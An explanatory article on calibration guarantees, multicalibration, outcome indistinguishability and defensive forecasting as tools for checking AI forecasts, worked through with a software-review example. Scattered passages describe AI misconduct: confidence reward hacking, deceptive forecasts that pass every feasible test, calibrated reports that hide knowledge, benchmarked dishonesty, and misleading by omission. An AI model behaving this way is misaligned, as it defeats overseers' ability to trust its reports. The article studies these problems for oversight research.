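# Calibration guarantees against bounded adversaries as tools for AI oversight and honest reporting

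## What is a calibration guarantee against a bounded adversary, and why would an overseer want one?

A calibration guarantee is a mathematical proof that a forecaster's probabilities will agree with what happens, in a sense someone can check by counting. A bounded adversary is anyone who tries to show that the probabilities are wrong but has limited computing power. Since the late 1990s, statisticians and computer scientists have proved theorems that combine the two ideas. The theorems differ in detail, but each states that no test in a given class can refute the forecaster.

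AI safety researchers are interested in these theorems because of the problem of oversight. Suppose an AI system writes a change to a company's payment software and reports a 97% probability that the change is safe. The engineer who must approve the change cannot work out that probability alone, and may not be able to tell whether 97% is more accurate than 60%. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call facts "latent" when the person asking cannot observe them. An AI can know more about such facts because it has more information, or because it draws better conclusions from the same information. In one of their examples, a drone sends its laser range readings to both its AI and a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the readings, and the AI may have a much better idea of what is in front of the drone.

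The *forecaster* issues the probabilities; in oversight, this is the AI. The *overseer* is the weaker party, a person or a trusted smaller model, that must decide whether to rely on the forecasts. An *outcome label* is the recorded answer used to check a forecast. For the software change, it might be a record of whether a fault appeared within a month, or a senior engineer's verdict. A *test* is a procedure with limited computing power for finding evidence that the forecasts are wrong.

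### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if about a fraction *v* of the cases given probability *v* turn out true. If an AI gives each of 200 software changes a 90% chance of being safe, about 180 of them should prove safe. If only 150 do, the AI is overconfident at that level, and the overseer can discover this without understanding any of the code.

Calibration also makes forecasts easy to act on. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true probability of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, using the forecast as the probability.

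Calibration alone, though, is a weak requirement. Suppose that of 1,000 software changes, 900 are routine and all safe, while the other 100 touch the login system and half of those are unsafe. In total, 950 are safe. A forecaster that reports 95% for every change is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the engineer decide which changes to inspect. A forecaster that reports 100% for the routine changes and 50% for the login changes is also calibrated, and far more useful. Gopalan and Hu note that, in general, always forecasting the average passes the calibration check just as well as forecasting the true probabilities. They add that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, say 60% and 30%, without contradiction, because each number describes how often it rains across all the days on which that forecaster would give that number.

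The forecaster that always reports 95% fails if the engineer checks the login changes separately, because only half of them are safe. Multicalibration extends this check by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection.

### Proper scoring rules

An older way to tell good forecasts from uninformative ones is to penalize errors. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His rule sets the penalty at (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

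Suppose a forecaster believes that a change is safe with probability 0.8. If it reports 0.8, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 1.0 would raise the expected penalty to 0.20, and reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. In general, for a belief *q* and a report *p*, the expected penalty equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when the report equals the belief. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the believed probability always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage the forecaster "to make careful assessments and to be honest".

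Brier's rule separates the two forecasters in the software example. The one that always reports 95% has an average penalty of 0.0475 per change, and the one that singles out the login changes has an average penalty of 0.025. But the engineer cannot tell from the score whether 0.025 is good. Perhaps nobody could predict which login changes will fail, or perhaps the forecaster missed a pattern. Gopalan and Hu explain that the average squared penalty is the sum of the forecaster's own error and the randomness of the outcomes, and that the outcome labels are not enough to determine how large each part is. This matters a good deal in oversight, where there may be no equally strong second forecaster to compare with.

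Developers can also use scoring rules to train language models. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, which encourages overconfident guessing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence along with its answer, and subtracted Brier's penalty on that confidence from the usual reward. They proved that the combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true chance of being right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 under the usual reward and 0.03 under the new one, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On unfamiliar question sets the improvement was smaller,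 with gaps of 0.46 under the usual reward and 0.21 under the new one.

A model can exploit a reward for calibrated confidence if the designer gets the formula wrong. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If a developer combines it with the correctness reward, a model can do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with zero confidence, than by giving its best guess with an honest 50% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the analysis to rewards in which the bonus for correctness varies with the stated confidence, and demonstrates "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets.

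### Tests of limited power

The idea of a bounded adversary comes from cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) introduces it with a coin toss. Alice flips a coin and Bob guesses how it will land. If Bob must guess before the flip, he wins half the time. If he may guess while the coin is in the air, he still wins half the time, because he cannot measure the motion that already determines the result. Precise instruments do not help him if he cannot process their readings before the coin lands. He might do better only if he connects them to a computer that can solve the equations of motion in time. How random the toss is therefore depends on the information and computing power of the person guessing.

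A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string by fixed rules. Someone with unlimited time could identify the string as the program's output by trying every seed. If the generator is sound, someone with realistic computing power cannot tell the string from a truly random one. Computer scientists call two sources of data *computationally indistinguishable* when no efficient procedure can tell samples of one from samples of the other. They measure a test's success by its *advantage*, the difference in how often it raises an alarm on the two sources. A test that raises an alarm on 52% of pseudorandom strings and 50% of truly random ones has an advantage of 0.02. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory*, credits the notion of indistinguishability to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who used it to define secure encryption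 as encryption where an eavesdropper cannot tell apart the encryptions of any two messages of equal length. Andrew Yao then applied the notion to random strings.

The same comparison works for forecasts. One set of cases has the real outcome labels. A copy has simulated labels, drawn at random according to the forecasts, so a case with a forecast of 70% is labeled "true" with probability 0.7. If no test in a chosen class can tell the real set from the copy with more than a tiny advantage, no one limited to those tests can refute the forecasts. Ordinary calibration is the simplest example. Gopalan and Hu show that forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when the real and simulated labels look identical to an observer who sees only the forecast and label for each case. Giving the tests more information yields stronger guarantees.

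The theorems are attractive to an overseer because it would be enough for the engineer to know that every check they can run comes out as it would if the 97% were right. The engineer does not need to produce the 97% or even follow the reasoning behind it.

Such forecasts can still be badly wrong about individual cases. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a world in which half of all cases are certain to turn out one way and half the other, but no efficient method can tell which is which. A forecast of 50% for every case is then wrong every time, and no observer with limited computing power will notice. The paper describes this forecast as the best computationally feasible understanding of that world.

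### Three research traditions

*Defensive forecasting* is a strategy for issuing forecasts one at a time. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed it in 2005, building on Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 work on calibration. The forecaster tracks its past errors and chooses each new probability to offset them, whatever happens next. The method doesn't assume that outcomes are random or follow any pattern, and Perdomo and Recht (2025) stress in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that it needs no knowledge of the future.

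*Logical induction* deals with mathematical statements, whose truth is already settled but may take too long to compute. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Their algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit of pi is a 7, if the digits are hard to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

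*Multicalibration* and *outcome indistinguishability* grew out of research on whether algorithms treat groups of people fairly. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to address predictors that do well on the whole population but badly on some part of it. In work presented in 2021, Dwork and colleagues restated the goal in cryptographic terms as outcome indistinguishability. Rothblum, in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, illustrates it with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes, and the program passes if the board cannot tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) applies this work to AI oversight by building outcome indistinguishability into a protocol in which AI systems argue in front of a weaker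 judge.

### Who the adversary is

All of these theorems concern a tester with limited powers, but the adversary people fear in AI alignment (the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) is the forecaster.

In cryptography, the honest user runs the pseudorandom generator and an attacker tests its output. Goldreich notes in a 2019 essay that cryptographers by default allow the attacker more resources than the user, because a determined attacker may be willing to spend more. In oversight these roles are reversed. The overseer, whom the guarantee is supposed to serve, does the attacker's job of looking for flaws. The AI is in the honest user's position and probably has more computing power than the overseer.

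Defensive forecasting does include a second opponent, since its theorems hold even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. But like the first opponent, this adversary works against the forecaster, and the guarantee still protects the forecaster.

If an AI is trying to predict well, forecasts that pass every test an overseer has the resources to run are about as much as the overseer could ask for, but passing those tests is also the aim of an AI that is trying to deceive. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry, though they don't consider a dishonest forecaster. Their results show that it is possible to learn an incorrect model whose errors efficient inspection cannot detect.

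### Three meanings of honest reporting

Whether such a guarantee helps depends on what the overseer means by an honest report. The overseer could mean that the report is accurate, that it matches what the forecaster believes, or that it has no tendency to mislead. A report can have one of these qualities without the others.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI itself considers most probable. An AI with poor information can therefore be honest and wrong. An AI might also know which login changes will fail and still report 95% for everything, so that its forecasts are calibrated but conceal what it knows. *Truthful AI* (2021) adds that people can apply the standard of honesty more strictly, because a completely honest AI may be possible, whereas hardly anyone can make many statements without ever being wrong.

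There is evidence that a model can have accurate beliefs without reporting them honestly. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, put 30 language models in situations that gave them a reason to say something false, then asked them about the same facts in a neutral way. Among the models in their main comparison, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty still applies.

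Belief is the hardest of the three to check. Ren and colleagues treated the answers a model gave consistently, when nothing pushed it to lie, as its beliefs. This is a reasonable proxy, but it still relies on the model's own answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that without insight into what a model takes to be true, the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined". The MASK benchmark also excludes misleading by omission. For example, an AI might correctly report a 99% chance that a change will pass the company's automated checks without mentioning that those checks never run the altered code.

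Calibration guarantees cover only the accuracy of forecasts, and only on the tests applied. Proper scoring rules seem to connect accuracy to belief, since a forecaster that wants the best score should report what it thinks, but this requires that the forecaster actually wants the score and that the outcome labels are correct. Friedl and colleagues show how training can go wrong even when every label is correct. Suppose developers train an AI to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's accurate verdicts as labels. The AI may learn to report whether the code is correct, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. Either way it gets a perfect score in training, because the two answers differ only on code whose faults the engineer cannot find. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that depends only on the AI's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest AI, even with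 perfect feedback throughout training.

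## How can a weaker checker test estimates it could not produce?

A checker can test forecasts without making its own by sorting cases into groups it can recognize and counting how many in each group turn out true. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 code changes a 0.9 probability of being safe, and 900 of them prove safe, so the forecasts are calibrated overall. But 400 of the changes touch login code, and only 312 of those (78%) are safe, compared with 588 of the other 600 (98%). The engineer overseeing the AI may not know how to judge whether a login change is safe, but can recognize one from the names of the altered files.

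The engineer can turn this into a test that returns "yes" when a change touches login code and is labeled "safe". The test returns "yes" with probability 0.312 on a change picked at random from the real records. In the copy with simulated labels, every change has a 0.9 chance of being labeled "safe", so the probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The test's advantage is 0.36 − 0.312 = 0.048.

### Three definitions

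Let *p*(*x*) be the forecast for case *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be the real probability that *x* turns out true. If the outcome is already fixed, *r*(*x*) is 0 or 1. A checker doesn't need to know *r*(*x*) for any single case, because the average of *r*(*x*) over a large group is close to the fraction of the group that turns out true, which anyone with the labels can compute.

A forecaster is *multiaccurate* on a collection of groups, with tolerance α, if for every group *S* in the collection

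|average of *r*(*x*) over *S* − average of *p*(*x*) over *S*| ≤ α.

For the login changes the two averages are 0.78 and 0.9, so the gap is 0.12.

*Multicalibration* applies the same condition separately to each forecast value *v*. Among the cases in *S* that receive the forecast *v*,

|average of *r*(*x*) − *v*| ≤ α.

Dwork and colleagues use a version that exempts values the forecaster gives to very few cases in a group, because a modest sample could not check them. The exempt cases make up at most a fraction α of any group.

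Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration because it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose another forecaster gives 200 of the login changes a 0.96 probability of being safe and the other 200 a probability of 0.60, although 156 changes in each half are safe. Its average forecast for the login changes is 0.78, which matches the share that are safe, so it is multiaccurate on that group. It is not multicalibrated, because 78% of the changes are safe at either forecast value. An engineer who trusted it would spend the available inspection time on the 200 changes given 0.60, which are no riskier than the other 200.

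*Outcome indistinguishability* replaces groups with tests. A test *A* takes a case and a label and answers 1 (yes) or 0 (no). A forecaster is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with advantage at most ε, if for every test in the class

|Pr[*A*(*x*, real label) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*x*, simulated label) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where Pr is the probability over a random choice of case and label. A yes is neither good nor bad in itself. Only the difference between the two rates counts, so the person who writes the test doesn't have to know what the right rate would be.

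Dwork and colleagues show that one standard for comparing forecasts directly with the real probabilities is too demanding. Under this standard, a test receives a real case and its label, together with either the real probability or the forecast, and should be unable to distinguish between the two. One simple test answers no with probability equal to the distance between the label and the number it receives. Passing this test requires forecasts close to the real probabilities whenever outcomes are nearly deterministic. If outcomes are deterministic but look random to every efficient program, no efficient forecaster can pass. Nobody could run the test in practice either, because nobody sees the real probabilities.

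### From groups to tests and back

Dwork and colleagues proved that multiaccuracy is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability for tests that see only the case and its label. Each group *S* defines a test that returns yes when the case is in *S* and its label is 1. The test's advantage is the share of cases in *S* multiplied by the gap between the average estimate and the average label in *S*. For the login group this is 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048, as before.

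In the other direction, each test defines two groups, the cases where it would return yes if the label were 1 and the cases where it would return yes if the label were 0. The test's advantage is at most the sum of the gaps on these two groups, so a forecaster that is multiaccurate within ε/2 on all such groups passes all the tests within ε. If the smallest group contains a share γ of all cases, getting multiaccuracy within α from the tests requires passing them within α × γ.

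Multicalibration has the same relationship to tests that also take the forecast as input. The matching test returns yes when the case is in *S*, the label is 1 and the forecast is *v*. In the proof, rounding forecasts to a grid of *m* values keeps the number of these tests finite. Multicalibration within ε/4 then implies an advantage of at most ε, and an advantage of at most α²γ/*m* implies multicalibration within α. With ten forecast values and groups as small as a tenth of all cases, the second conversion requires an advantage of at most 0.0001 to guarantee calibration within 0.1.

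A test that is quick to run converts into groups whose membership is quick to decide, and the reverse also holds. An overseer can therefore write down either the groups that seem important or the tests that seem worth running.

### The repair algorithm

A successful test also shows how to improve the forecasts. Dwork and colleagues give an algorithm that builds on the one Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed for multicalibration:

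1. Start with any forecasts, for example 0.5 for every case.
2. For each test, measure Δ, the rate of yes answers on real labels minus the rate on simulated labels.
3. If no test has a Δ larger than ε in size, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick a test that does. For each case, work out δ(*x*) = *A*(*x*, 1) − *A*(*x*, 0). This is 1 if the test says yes only to a label of 1, −1 if it says yes only to a label of 0, and 0 if the label makes no difference.
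5. Add (Δ/2) × δ(*x*) to every forecast, cut off any result below 0 or above 1, and return to step 2.

In the code example, the forecasts start at 0.9 and the login test has Δ = −0.048. δ is 1 for a login change, because the test's answer depends on whether the change is safe, and 0 for any other change, because the answer is always no. The algorithm therefore lowers the login forecasts by 0.024, from 0.9 to 0.876, and leaves the others unchanged. This reduces the login test's advantage to 0.4 × 0.096 = 0.0384, so the next round lowers the login forecasts by a smaller amount. If ε is 0.01, the login test stops succeeding after eight rounds, with the login forecasts at about 0.80. A similar test for changes that don't touch login code also starts with an advantage of 0.048, because it answers yes at a rate of 0.588 on real labels and 0.54 on simulated ones. Five rounds with that test raise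 the other forecasts to about 0.97.

When the groups are this simple, the engineer can skip the small steps and replace the forecasts with the observed rates, 0.78 and 0.98. This lowers the squared error by 0.4 × 0.12² + 0.6 × 0.08² = 0.0096. The average of Brier's penalty, which the engineer can calculate from the labels, also falls, from 0.09 to 0.0804. The algorithm's small steps, however, are safe for every possible test, including tests whose groups overlap in complicated ways.

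### Why the repairs come to an end

The process eventually stops, even though fixing the forecasts for one group could spoil them for another. The proof tracks the average of (*r*(*x*) − *p*(*x*))², the squared distance between the real probabilities and the forecasts. Nobody can compute this average, but every repair provably reduces it.

The argument starts from an identity. Replacing simulated labels with real ones changes how often a label of 1 appears, by *r*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) for each case, and this affects the test's answer only where δ(*x*) is not zero. So

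Δ = average of (*r*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)) × δ(*x*).

The repair adds (Δ/2) × δ(*x*) to each forecast. Expanding the square shows that the squared error falls by

Δ × average of (*r*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)) × δ(*x*) − (Δ²/4) × average of δ(*x*)².

The first term is Δ² by the identity. The second is at most Δ²/4, because δ(*x*)² is never more than 1. The squared error therefore falls by at least three quarters of Δ². Limiting forecasts to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase this error, since the real probabilities lie in that range.

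A repair happens only when |Δ| > ε, so each one removes more than 3ε²/4 of squared error. The total squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below zero, so there can be at most 4/(3ε²) repairs, or about 13,300 for ε = 0.01. In the code example, the first repair removes about 0.0021, more than the 0.0017 that the proof guarantees.

The limit on the number of repairs depends only on ε, not on the number of tests or the complexity of the world. A checker that doesn't know the real probabilities can therefore push the forecasts towards them, provided it has labels and a test that succeeds. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the forecasts get close. The algorithm stops when no test succeeds, and the squared error may still be large.

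### Four levels of access

How much a test can detect depends on the information it can access, and Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access. In the table, *s* is the size of the largest test in elementary logical operations, *q* is the number of queries a test may make, and *d* is the number of bits that describe a case. O(...) means "up to a constant factor".

| Level | What a test sees besides the case and its label | Size of forecaster that is always enough |
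|---|---|---|
| Samples ("no-access") | nothing | O(*s*/ε²) |
| Forecasts ("sample-access") | the forecast for that case | O(*s*/ε²) |
| Queries ("oracle-access") | forecasts for up to *q* cases of its choice | *s* × *q*^O(1/ε²) |
| Code ("code-access") | the forecaster's complete program | *d*^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

At the sample level, the engineer gets a file of code changes, each labeled safe or unsafe, and must work out whether the labels are real or simulated. At the next level, the file also lists the AI's forecast for each change. With query access, the engineer can edit a few lines of a change from the file and ask for a forecast for the edited version. With code access, the engineer can also study the AI's program.

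Queries help only if the tester can choose them in response to the case at hand. Dwork and colleagues consider an auditor who may question the forecaster without limit beforehand, but must then lose access and keep only notes of a fixed length. This auditor can do no more than someone who sees the forecasts and has a longer list of tests, with one version of each test for every possible set of notes. Ten bits of notes, for example, allow 1,024 versions of each test.

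### What it costs to pass stronger tests

The sizes in the table come from the repair algorithm. The repaired forecaster is a program containing the tests that led to its repairs. At the two lower levels, each repair adds two runs of a test, one for each possible label, and a little arithmetic. After about 1/ε² repairs, the program's size is O(*s*/ε²), however complicated the real outcomes are.

Tests with query access call the forecaster, so the new forecaster must contain copies of the old one. If a test makes *q* queries, the new forecaster needs *q* copies for each of the two test runs, plus one for the old forecast. With ten queries, the program can grow by a factor of 21 in one round and about 4 million in five rounds.

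The figure for code access is larger still. It applies to tests whose size may grow as a fixed power of the length of the forecaster's program, and it is so large because such tests can run or analyze the whole program. A much smaller forecaster can satisfy tests that do less work. If the work grows only as the square root of the program's length, for example, a forecaster of size about *s*/ε⁴ is enough.

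These are upper limits, and Dwork and colleagues show that no construction can do better in general if a standard conjecture about counting cliques is true. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all connected to each other. The best known methods for counting cliques of *k* points take time that grows roughly as the size of the network raised to a multiple of *k*, and most researchers believe that no method avoids this.

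A tester with access to a forecaster can check a clique count without doing the whole count. In a clique of four, each member has the other three as neighbors, and those three form a clique. To check the number of cliques of four, the tester asks the forecaster for the number of cliques of three among each point's neighbors, adds up the answers and divides by four, because each clique of four is counted once for each member. For example, in a network of five people who all know each other, each person's four acquaintances form four cliques of three. The sum is 20, and dividing by four gives 5, the correct number of cliques of four.

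The proof uses a series of such checks, each building on the one before. The first test checks the smallest cases without help. A forecaster that passes it must be right about most small cases, so the next test can use those answers to check slightly larger ones. Some of the answers may still be wrong, so each test spreads its queries over randomly altered networks and takes a majority vote. The construction also reduces each count to a yes-or-no outcome, because the theorem is about binary forecasts. For a network of *n* points, each test makes about *n* queries and takes about *n*³ steps, even when the final question would take far longer to answer directly. A forecaster that passes the whole series within ε = 1/(100*k*) must do almost as much computation as counting cliques of *k* points requires.

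Here a weak checker tests an estimate it could not produce, and it needs almost no real labels. Once the forecaster has passed the tests on smaller cliques, correct answers to the next question will almost always pass, so a shortfall on simulated labels must come from the forecaster. But the method requires hard questions that break down into easier ones of the same kind, and the question of whether a code change is safe may not.

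A second lower bound needs a weaker assumption, that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory cannot be solved quickly, even using random choices. Under that assumption, some set of fast tests exists that no fast forecaster can pass. The required advantage is much smaller here, and nobody can generate the cases efficiently. Both lower bounds also apply when the tests can see the forecaster's code, if they are large enough to run it.

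In both constructions, an AI of realistic size can fail fair tests because it lacks the computing power to pass them, so an overseer with query access should not treat failure as proof of dishonesty. But the constructions use outcomes chosen to be hard, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary forecasting problems.

### What auditors should be able to see

An auditor who can query a forecaster can run much stronger tests than one with the same computing power who sees only its past forecasts. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors of the risk-scoring programs used in courts, for example, should have at least query access. The theorem shows that queries can reveal errors that past forecasts don't, but it doesn't measure how much auditors miss in practice.

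Outside evaluators of AI companies have recently gained access that is broader in some ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for the nonprofit METR, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI's November pilot appears narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people from one evaluator working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the pilot falls far short of what the company promised. The theorem concerns a more specific question than either arrangement, which is whether evaluators can choose cases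 to put to a model in response to what they have just seen, and compare its forecasts with outcomes.

### How many labeled cases a check needs

A few hundred labels are enough to detect a large error in a large group. If 0.9 were the right probability for the 400 login changes, about 360 of them would be safe, with a typical deviation of 6. Only 312 are. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this shortfall, even if the engineer found the group by searching through a million others.

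Smaller errors take more labels. To measure a test's rate of yes answers to within a given margin, the number of labeled cases must grow as one over the square of the margin. The number of tests matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives the following numbers for a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence that every measurement is within it:

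| Number of tests | Labeled cases that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 18,400 |
| 1,000 | about 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 87,500 |

With a margin of 0.05, each number is 25 times smaller. An overseer who can get a few thousand reliable labels can therefore run a very long list of tests, but cannot detect very small errors.

These numbers apply to forecasts that stay fixed during the check. Repaired forecasts are harder to check because they depend on the labels used to repair them, and checking them on the same labels can make them look better than they are. The simplest remedy is to collect new labels for every round. Dwork and colleagues calculate that this takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, and note that more careful methods need fewer.

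*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many labels the best possible method needs to learn a multicalibrated forecaster. It measures error by adding up the calibration gaps at all forecast values within a group, weighting each by the share of cases it affects, and taking the worst group. By this measure, the best method needs about 1/ε³ labels, again apart from logarithmic factors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷. Ignoring constants, when ε is 0.1 these come to a thousand labels and ten million.

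Calibration without groups needs only about 1/ε² labels, because a forecaster can estimate the overall average and report it for every case. A fixed number of groups doesn't change this rate. Three groups, for example, divide the cases into at most eight combinations, and the forecaster only has to estimate the average in each. But the maximum number of combinations doubles with each new group and exceeds a million at 20 groups. The paper proves that the number of labels needed rises to 1/ε³ if the number of groups can grow even slowly as ε shrinks. The proof uses groups chosen so that coarse averages are not enough and the forecaster has to learn the real probabilities in detail. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that far fewer labels can be enough when the tests don't see the forecasts.

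Besides obtaining labels, someone has to find a test that succeeds. Trying every test takes time in proportion to the length of the list, which is infeasible if the list contains, say, every short program. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that the search is in general as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best-fitting rule when no rule fits perfectly. For some kinds of rules, machine learning methods solve this problem well enough in practice. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes how to avoid an explicit search by training a simple model repeatedly, each time with the current forecast as an extra input.

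Checking an existing forecaster can be harder than building a new one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns a multicalibrated forecaster from about 1/ε³ labels without going through the groups one by one. It also shows that estimating the multicalibration error of an existing forecaster can require more computation than running this algorithm. So an overseer might find it easier to produce multicalibrated forecasts from the labels than to measure the multicalibration error of the AI's own forecasts.

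These counts depend on the labels being correct and on future cases coming from the same source as the labeled ones. An unpredictable stream of questions needs a different kind of guarantee.

### What the list of tests leaves out

The guarantee covers only the tests on the list. Suppose the engineer has repaired the forecasts to 0.78 for login changes and 0.98 for the rest. Of the login changes, 100 alter the password-reset procedure, and only 40 of those are safe. The other 300 include 272 safe changes, so the login group still has 312 safe changes in total. A test for password-reset changes would have an advantage of 0.078 − 0.04 = 0.038. If nobody thought to include that test, the forecasts pass every test on the list but are still far too high for the riskiest changes.

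Even a test on the list can miss a severe error if the group it checks is small. Suppose 1% of the changes touch the encryption keys, and the AI gives each of them a 0.98 probability of being safe when only 48% are. The gap is 0.5, but the test's advantage is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. An overseer who accepts any advantage below 0.01 would accept these estimates. To rule out a gap of α in a group that makes up a share γ of the cases, the overseer has to set ε at α × γ or lower, and a smaller ε requires more labels.

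The definitions also consider one case at a time, and someone who studies many cases together can gain a larger advantage. Dwork and colleagues prove that combining *m* cases multiplies the advantage by at most *m*, if the tests can query the forecaster and draw on earlier real cases. The forecaster would have to pass the single-case tests within 0.0001 to guarantee that someone who examines 100 changes together has an advantage below 0.01.

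Sometimes the missing test depends on information that nobody recorded. If the engineer's file doesn't show who wrote each change, no test can reveal that the AI is overconfident about new employees' work. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding such information when it becomes available, adding tests that use it, and continuing the repairs from the current forecasts. The squared-error argument still applies, so new information can lead to only a limited number of further repairs. A person can sometimes add the decisive fact with little effort, even when no amount of computation on the old file would have revealed it.

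## Do the guarantees hold for an unpredictable stream of questions?

An engineer who reviews code changes as they arrive cannot assume that next month's changes will resemble last month's. The company may adopt a new programming language, or an attacker may submit changes chosen to mislead the AI. A forecaster can still pass a fixed list of tests, wherever the questions come from, provided it learns each outcome before it makes the next forecast. Some questions don't meet that condition. For example, whether any input can crash a program is a mathematical question that may take years to settle or may stay open forever. Logical induction extends the guarantee to such questions, but only in the long run, and its theorems put no useful limit on how long that is.

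### Choosing a forecast that no bettor can beat

Defensive forecasting treats each test as a bettor. When the forecast is *p*, the bettor can buy or sell shares at price *p*. Each share pays 1 if the change is safe and 0 if not, so buying *f* shares gains *f* × (*y* − *p*), where *y* is the outcome. The number of shares may depend on the forecast and on anything the engineer can see about the change. A bettor that keeps winning has found a pattern in the forecaster's errors, and so has one that keeps losing, because reversing its bets would win. The forecaster therefore tries to keep every bettor's total gain close to zero.

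In betting terms, the method that Perdomo and Recht describe has four steps:

1. Add up each bettor's winnings so far, counting losses as negative.
2. Merge the bettors into one by multiplying each bettor's stake by its winnings so far and adding the results. This gives a combined stake *S*(*p*), the number of shares the merged bettor would buy at price *p*.
3. If *S*(1) is zero or more, forecast 1. If *S*(0) is zero or less, forecast 0. Otherwise, forecast a value of *p* at which *S*(*p*) = 0.
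4. Observe the outcome and return to step 1.

The merged bettor cannot profit from any of these forecasts, because nobody gains by buying at a price of 1 or selling at a price of 0, and a bettor whose stake is zero makes no bet.

A suitable forecast always exists if the stakes change continuously with the price. When neither 0 nor 1 works, the merged bettor would buy at a price of 0 and sell at a price of 1, so *S* is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Because *S* is continuous, it must equal zero at some price in between, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving the interval. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) stated their original result in *Defensive forecasting* for any continuous gambling strategy.

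Suppose there are two bettors. The "low" bettor buys 1 − *p* shares, so it bets most when the forecast *p* is low, and the "high" bettor buys *p* shares. Four code changes arrive, and all but the second are safe.

| Round | Combined stake at price *p* | Forecast | Outcome | Low bettor's total | High bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | safe | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | unsafe | 0.25 | −0.75 |
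| 3 | 0.25 − *p* | 0.25 | safe | 0.81 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 0.81 − 1.38*p* | 0.59 | safe | 0.98 | −0.32 |

In round 1 there is no history, so any forecast will do. Both bettors then win a little, and in round 2 the merged bettor wants to buy 0.25 shares at any price, so the only defense is to set the price at 1. The change turns out to be unsafe, and the high bettor loses a full share. So in round 3 the merged bettor bets with the low bettor and against the high one. Its stake is 0.25(1 − *p*) − 0.75*p* = 0.25 − *p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.25. The same calculation gives a forecast of 0.59 in round 4 and would give 0.75 in round 5.

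None of these forecasts involved looking at the code, and the second gave 100% to an unsafe change. The method promises only that the totals will stay small. To see why they do, add up the squares of the two totals. In each round this sum changes by

2 × *S*(*p*) × (*y* − *p*) + (sum of squared stakes) × (*y* − *p*)².

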